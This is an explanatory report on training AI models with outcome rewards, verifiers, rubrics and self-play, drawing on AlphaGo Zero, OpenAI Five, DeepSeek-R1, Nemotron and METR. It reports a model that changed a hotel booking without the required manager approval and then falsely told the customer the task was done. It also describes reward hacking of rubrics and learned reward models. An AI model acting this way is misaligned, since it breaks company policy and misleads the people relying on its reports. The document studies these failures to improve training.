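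A larger model supplied this judge's training labels and also graded the final tests, so part of the gain could reflect that model's grading biases. People who checked 500 of the gradings mostly agreed with them, which lessens this concern. The advantage was smaller on other benchmarks. With a second training method, confidence-based rewards beat the rule-based check by 3.7 points on the exam questions, 1.0 point on mathematics benchmarks and 2.3 points on general ones.

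A model isn't always the better judge of a hard-to-check answer. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, compared several judges on 750 solutions to mathematics problems whose answers have awkward formats. The last column is the first minus the second:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strictest rule-based checker | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
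| Best rule-based checker | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Language model trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| Reward model, lenient threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| Reward model, strict threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

The best program had the highest J and no false positives. If 2% of attempts were actually correct, about 96% of the attempts the lenient reward model accepted would be wrong.

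Tao and colleagues' method combines the two types of judge. The program accepts or rejects each attempt, and the reward model ranks attempts only within each group. A rejected attempt can therefore never outscore an accepted one, but eight rejected attempts can still get different scores, which gives GRPO a training signal. On problems that are hard to check, the combination scored 66.3%, compared with 57.1% for the program alone and 54.6% for the reward model alone. A language model graded these tests as well.

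This protection is weaker when every attempt fails, because the reward model then determines all the differences within the group. If training divides by the standard deviation, even tiny differences produce full-sized credits.

### Checking what the agent left behind

Customer service seems hard to judge from a conversation, since an agent can claim to have done something it didn't do. Microsoft's ThinkingBox gives the agent a simulated customer and a working set of business records. After the attempt, programs check the records for required and unwanted changes, rather than relying on what the agent said. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces ThinkingBox, describes a benchmark of 507 such tasks.

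In one task, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, Microsoft, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the customer that everything was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, rewarded by checks of the records, the model left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts. Across the benchmark, the number of tasks it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

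An agent with a 95% chance of success on each attempt would pass 20 times in a row only 36% of the time. Microsoft produced these results on its own benchmark, but the training tasks came from outside that benchmark, so the agent didn't simply memorise the test.

ThinkingBox makes new kinds of work easy to judge by placing them in a simulated business. Someone has to build that simulation and specify the correct final records for every task. The checking programs can miss whatever the specification leaves out. For instance, an untouched booking doesn't by itself show that the agent asked a manager for approval.

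### Rubrics for open-ended work

A legal memo or a business recommendation may have no reference answer or correct final record. Trainers then often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model marks as met or not met.

Depending on its wording, a criterion can reject good answers or accept bad ones. *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), Paper Instruments' account of training a model for professional work, gives an example about a financial forecast. A criterion requiring one exact phrase would reject two of three good answers, while one requiring "a useful forecast update" would accept three incomplete ones. The company's preferred version lists what the board can approve immediately and what still needs a lawyer's clearance. The company reports an average gain of 4.1 points across six benchmarks after training on such rubrics, but this is a claim about its own product.

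Rubrics can also give partial credit on tasks that do have right answers. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-14B to use databases, calendars and other tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each attempt, and the reward was the share of essential criteria the attempt met. On the MCP Atlas benchmark, the model met at least three-quarters of the criteria on 17.3% of tasks, up from 7.7%. In one example task, the model had to count support tickets and calculate a percentage, and a program could have checked both results.

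A pass-or-fail reward would have given more signal than Dumitru and colleagues claim. They argue that it would have given none on the more than 85% of attempts that didn't fully succeed, but if every task had a 7.7% pass rate, 47% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one pass and so give some signal. Scale's report includes no run with a pass-or-fail reward, so it doesn't show how much the rubric added.

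Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that show what can go wrong with rubrics over a longer run. When a weak model judged answers to medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge prevented this rise. But when other models compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric left out something that mattered.

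A model's judgement is safer when it has something independent to compare an answer with. On the HealthBench benchmark, a medical model trained with rubrics written with the help of reference answers scored 35.9, compared with 32.0 for one trained with rubrics written without them. The expert answers that Su and colleagues used and the business records in ThinkingBox serve the same purpose, so those methods do extend outcome rewards to more kinds of task. Without such a comparison, a rubric makes it easy to judge whether an answer meets a list of criteria, but a model can get steadily better at meeting them while its answers get worse, and this can't be detected from the reward alone.

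## The record of large training runs and of systems in use

Developers trained the best-known systems at a far larger scale than that of most experiments so far, and usually only once. Their accounts therefore show that a result is possible, but not which parts of the training produced it.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, started with random moves and no human games to copy. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of playing against itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, given at the end of a game that usually lasts about 150 moves.

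However, the program's neural network didn't learn its moves directly from those results. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a procedure that gives it a target for every move:

1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network's own suggestions and its estimates of who is winning.
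2. It counts how often the search tried each move and turns the counts into probabilities π.
3. It plays a move according to those probabilities.
4. When the game ends, it labels every position with the result z.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its suggested probabilities p move closer to π and its predicted result v moves closer to z.

Apart from a penalty on large weights, the network minimises

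(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log p(a)

The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose by itself, so the network improves by copying the search, and a better network improves the next search. In the largest version, the network alone had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055, while the full program with search had 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games.

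The information in these targets still comes from the rules and wins and losses, because the search relies on a value estimate that the network learned from final results. AlphaGo Zero therefore turned an outcome reward into guidance for every move without human knowledge of strategy. But it needed a perfect simulator in which it could try a move, look ahead and undo it.

Self-play also solved the problem of rare success. One side wins every game, so the pass rate is always 50%, the rate at which a result carries a full bit of information. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games and so at most 4.9 million bits, close to the 5.3 million that Thinking Machines counted for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But those games also contained roughly 700 million moves, each with its own training target from the search.

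Silver and colleagues also trained a network to imitate human experts. This network predicted professional players' moves more accurately than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of training. The result is good evidence that imitation isn't the best route to strong play. It doesn't show how strong the program would have become if it had learned from wins and losses without search.

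### OpenAI Five

OpenAI took a different approach with Dota 2, a real-time video game between two teams of five in which players see only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training. A game lasts about 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions, more than 100 times as many as a game of Go.

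The agent trained with PPO, mostly by playing against its latest version. Instead of a search, Berner and colleagues used their own knowledge of the game to reward progress:

| Event | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Winning the game | +5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | +6 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Each second in the wrong lane of the map | −0.15 |

At the start of a game, a character earned 6 points for gaining 1,000 gold, while winning earned 5. Rewards for everything except victory shrank by 40% every ten minutes of play so that the busy final phase wouldn't dominate. Berner and colleagues based the scheme loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that the guarantee of that method doesn't apply to theirs.

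These extra rewards mattered because of discounting. With the baseline horizon of 180 seconds, a victory 45 minutes away keeps only about 0.00003% of its value at the start of the game, so early decisions depended almost entirely on the other rewards. Giving an already skilled agent a horizon of 6 to 12 minutes raised its win rate, which suggests that PPO could assign credit across thousands of decisions.

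Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the only reward was for winning or losing, with a horizon of one hour. The agent scored 155 on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 105, and the agent that beat the champions 254. To the researchers' surprise, it consistently beat the hand-written program, although it learned much more slowly than an agent trained with the detailed reward.

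The agent with the sparse reward seemed weaker at the start of a game than in the fights near the end, as one would expect if information about the result reached late decisions first. The experiment shows that an outcome reward can train useful behaviour over 20,000 decisions when self-play keeps the win rate near one half. The run was too small to show whether such a reward could have produced a champion.

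### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model, R1-Zero, without search or rewards for progress. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and trained it using GRPO, with no fine-tuning on worked solutions. To set the reward, a program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran code for programming problems against tests. The model earned a second reward, of equal weight, for marking off its reasoning in the required format. No model judged the answers or the reasoning.

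Each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 updates, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although the reward for correct answers encouraged these habits only indirectly.

DeepSeek initially limited each R1-Zero attempt to 32,768 tokens, then doubled the limit after 8,200 updates. Accuracy jumped at that point, so the final score partly reflects the longer limit. An attempt could run to many thousands of tokens but was always a single turn, because the model wrote each solution without using tools or receiving feedback. R1-Zero is therefore strong evidence that outcome rewards can train long reasoning, but weaker evidence that they can train agents that must act hundreds of times in a changing environment.

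The base model mattered as much as the verifier. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which didn't improve meaningfully on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer, but larger models did improve. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind R1-Zero, had been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek says this made plausible solutions common enough to be found during reinforcement learning.

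Size alone doesn't explain the failures. A later 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on the AIME after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

Smaller models learned more from copying the reasoning of a large model trained with outcome rewards than from being trained with those rewards themselves. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 updates, and it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. A Qwen model of the same size that was fine-tuned on samples from the larger R1 scored 72.6%.

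### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards and search

DeepSeek also tried process reward models and gives three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- The policy learns to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining that model takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

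The company still found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but it objected that they added too little during large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

DeepSeek also tried the kind of tree search that AlphaGo Zero used. The number of possible continuations grows far faster in text than in Go, where each position has a limited number of legal moves. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, but this made it get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a model to judge partial solutions, which DeepSeek found hard to train. DeepSeek therefore didn't get the richer training target that search gave AlphaGo Zero for every move, even though final answers in mathematics are as easy to check as the winner of a game.

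DeepSeek has a capable team, but it gives reasons for its failed attempts without publishing their scores. It also says the failures don't prove that the methods can't work. Its objections apply least to tasks such as Sokoban, where a solver can evaluate each move exactly.

Tests for software engineering tasks took so long to run that DeepSeek didn't use reinforcement learning on them at scale, and R1 was not much better at these tasks than its predecessor. This supports Wei's condition that checking should be fast. DeepSeek still predicts, much as Wei does, that reinforcement learning could solve any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however complex it is for humans. Its failures with small models show that the starting model also has to be good enough.

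### How developers train agents in 2026

Several developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have since described how they reward agents. The most detailed of these accounts is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Before any reinforcement learning, NVIDIA fine-tuned the model on more than 7 million examples, including many that other models had produced. Reinforcement learning then had three main stages:

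1. The model trained on 21 environments at once, including mathematics, programming, safety, puzzles and the use of tools. NVIDIA removed tasks that the model always solved and ordered the rest by difficulty.
2. The model fixed bugs in real software projects, with a pass-or-fail reward from the tests.
3. A reward model based on human preferences scored its answers, as it had also done during the first stage.

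NVIDIA trained the model on software engineering in a separate stage because attempts at those tasks took much longer and would have delayed the others. It also found that training on one environment at a time made the model much worse at other tasks, while training on all of them together gave steady gains.

NVIDIA reports in a developer guide that Nemotron 3 Super's reinforcement learning used about 1.2 million attempts in total. The first stage used 4,096 attempts per update, so it had at most about 290 updates. R1-Zero trained on more than four times as many attempts at a much narrower set of tasks. The comparison suggests that much of Nemotron 3 Super's ability came from fine-tuning, although a model can learn far more from some kinds of attempt than from others.

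Nemotron 3 Super was also trained on more than outcome rewards. For long agent tasks, NVIDIA used a method called PivotRL, which starts from recordings of successful attempts by an expert model. It picks out turns where the model being trained is uncertain and rewards an action if it is similar enough to the expert's. The horizon is then a single turn, even if the recorded task took dozens. NVIDIA chose this method because running complete attempts for every update took a lot of computation. It applied PivotRL to programming, search, command-line work and conversations with customers, so the model's skill at these tasks can't be attributed to outcome rewards alone.

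NVIDIA's guide nevertheless advises developers to begin with a pass-or-fail reward and to add intermediate rewards only if they measure real progress. It warns that too many intermediate rewards can teach a model to collect them instead of doing the task. It also recommends scoring 50 to 100 outputs before training and comparing the scores with a person's judgement.

NVIDIA trained its later models on more kinds of work in one stage. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage that covers software engineering, search, office tasks, mathematics, and code, with 16 attempts per task. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports training the newest models on verifiable tasks and human preferences together, with the verifier or reward model for each environment scoring the attempts made there.

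Other developers can reuse these verifiers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes GRPO training with NVIDIA's collection of environments, including multi-step command-line tasks. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes environments as modules that anyone can install, each with one or more functions that score a single attempt or a whole group of attempts. Building a good verifier still takes a lot of work, but sharing it saves other developers from repeating that work. Any error in a shared verifier would also be passed on to them.

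### Progress measured in human time

All these reports give benchmark scores, but scores from different domains are hard to compare. These are some of Nemotron 3 Super's results:

| Benchmark | Task | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 90.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 81.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real projects | 60.5% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 31.3% |
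| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Multi-step work in a command line | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 18.3% |

Each of these tasks has a known answer or a set of tests, yet the scores range from 18% to 90%, so ease of judging doesn't determine how well a model does. The scores also partly reflect how hard the designers made each benchmark.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares tasks by how long they take people. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human professionals take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This differs from the number of decisions before a reward, because a task that takes a person eight hours might take an agent 50 commands or 5,000.

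METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) finds that the time horizon of AI models on software and research tasks doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and has doubled every 89 days since 2024. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours in 2026, and the current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

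A model's 50% horizon can be much longer than the tasks it completes reliably. If every minute of a task carries the same risk of failure, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. Real tasks don't follow this formula exactly, but professional work often requires a success rate far above 50%.

METR found similar exponential trends in other domains. In early results from 2025, horizons for mathematics contests, science questions, video understanding and software were roughly similar, but the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* illustrates the same gap with OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People completed about 73% of the tasks, taking a median of about 112 seconds, while the best systems at the time completed a little over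 40%.

The OSWorld figures are too old to describe current systems, but they still provide a counterexample. A program can check whether an OSWorld task succeeded, much as tests check a patch, yet models were much worse at two-minute computer tasks than at software tasks that took people far longer. A likely reason is that models had learned much more from text and code than from screens and mouse clicks.

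There is no comparable horizon for open-ended research or most professional work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR also compares models with new employees or outside contractors, not with people who know the organisation well. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

### Whether easy judging explains fast progress

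Models have improved quickly at mathematics and code, where results are easy to judge. The ease of judging may have caused the quick improvement, but the two could also occur together for other reasons.

One is the selection of benchmarks, which already weakens Wei's own argument. Imagine 100 kinds of task, of which half are easy to judge, and suppose that ease of judging makes no difference to progress:

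| | Easy to judge | Hard to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of task | 50 | 50 |
| Kinds with a benchmark | 40 | 4 |
| Solved benchmarks | 20 | 2 |

If AI had solved 20 of 40 benchmarks that are easy to judge and 2 of 4 that are hard to judge, the success rate would be 50% in both groups, but 20 of the 22 solved benchmarks (91%) would be easy to judge. Someone who looked only at the solved benchmarks would see strong support for verifier's law even though it was false.

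Comparing success rates within the two groups would avoid this error, but turning a hard-to-judge task into a benchmark changes the task. "Write a useful market analysis" might become a list of 20 facts that the analysis should mention. Higher scores on the list may then be poor evidence of better analyses. METR's comparison across domains has the same limitation, because a time horizon can only be calculated from tasks that somebody can mark as successes or failures. The comparison therefore includes hardly any variation in how easy results are to judge, which it would need in order to test the effect of that property.

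Training and measurement also share tools. *INTELLECT-3*'s developers use their environments for both, and NVIDIA's guide describes evaluations and training environments as two sides of the same system. Developers can usually train a skill that they can measure automatically. Scores should therefore rise fastest where measurement is easiest, even if related but unmeasured skills improve more slowly.

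DeepSeek's results show how this can make hard-to-judge work appear to improve quickly. After R1-Zero, the company built the final R1 in several stages that added fine-tuning, rewards for reasoning, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. These are the scores before and after the last stage of reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Judged by | R1-Zero | Before the last stage | Final R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
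| AIME 2024 | Exact answer | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests | 43.2 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Another model | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | Another model | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The largest gains were on the two benchmarks of general helpfulness, whose questions have no correct answers. DeepSeek had already done most of its training on reasoning by then, so there was less left to gain on mathematics. But the helpfulness reward also resembled the benchmarks. To train that reward model, DeepSeek had another of its models compare pairs of answers using ArenaHard's prompt format. R1 probably became both more helpful and better at getting high scores from models that judge helpfulness. DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

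### Data, investment and demand

Even with perfect measurements, mathematics and code would differ from other fields in more ways than how easy they are to judge. A great deal of public code and mathematics is available for pretraining. Software companies build the models, use them every day, and can sell them to other programmers. Any of these advantages could speed up progress without a better verifier.

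To train models for customer service and similar conversations, NVIDIA used 15,588 conversations from 5 domains for an earlier model and 279,116 from 838 domains for Nemotron 3 Super. If the newer model handles customers better, the extra conversations could account for as much of the gain as the verifiers.

However, the supply of training data depends partly on how easy results are to judge. NVIDIA generated many candidate programs for graphics processors, ran them, and kept the fastest one that worked. It also used a language model to filter its customer conversations and kept the successful ones. A good verifier therefore helps produce demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. A comparison that held the amount of training data constant would miss this part of the verifier's effect.

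Demand for a task can also make it easier to judge. Nemotron 3 Ultra's training included office work with automatic checks, and ThinkingBox's simulated businesses let programs judge customer service. Somebody invested in those verifiers because the work was valuable. The fast progress that follows in such cases may owe as much to the investment as to the ease of judging.

A more convincing test would compare progress in a field that gained a good verifier at a known date with progress in a similar field that did not. Formal mathematics might allow such a comparison if researchers could separate the effect of automatic proof checking from the effects of the data and attention that arrived with it. DeepSeek's R1 provides a weak version of this test, since it improved much less at fixing software, where tests run slowly, than at short programming problems. But the two kinds of task also differ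 in length and in the knowledge they require.

### What developers have not published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about training their leading models than DeepSeek or NVIDIA do. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning for its o-series reasoning models but has not published a full account of the rewards. Outsiders therefore don't know how much of the training used final results, step rewards or human preferences, or how the mix differs between mathematics, software and office work.

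The open reports are also incomplete. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA reports the number of verifiers and datasets and a total of 1.2 million attempts, but not how many of those attempts were long agent tasks and how many were single answers. The published scores are for the finished model, so readers can't use them to separate the effect of the pass-or-fail software stage from that of PivotRL or fine-tuning.

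Such reports would be far more informative if they gave four figures for each environment: the pass rate before training, the number of actions in a typical successful attempt, the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, and the gain when training uses only the final result. Developers probably have the first two already, because they need them to choose tasks and set time limits. The third requires an audit and the fourth an extra training run, which at this scale may cost more than a developer will spend to find out what caused the gains.
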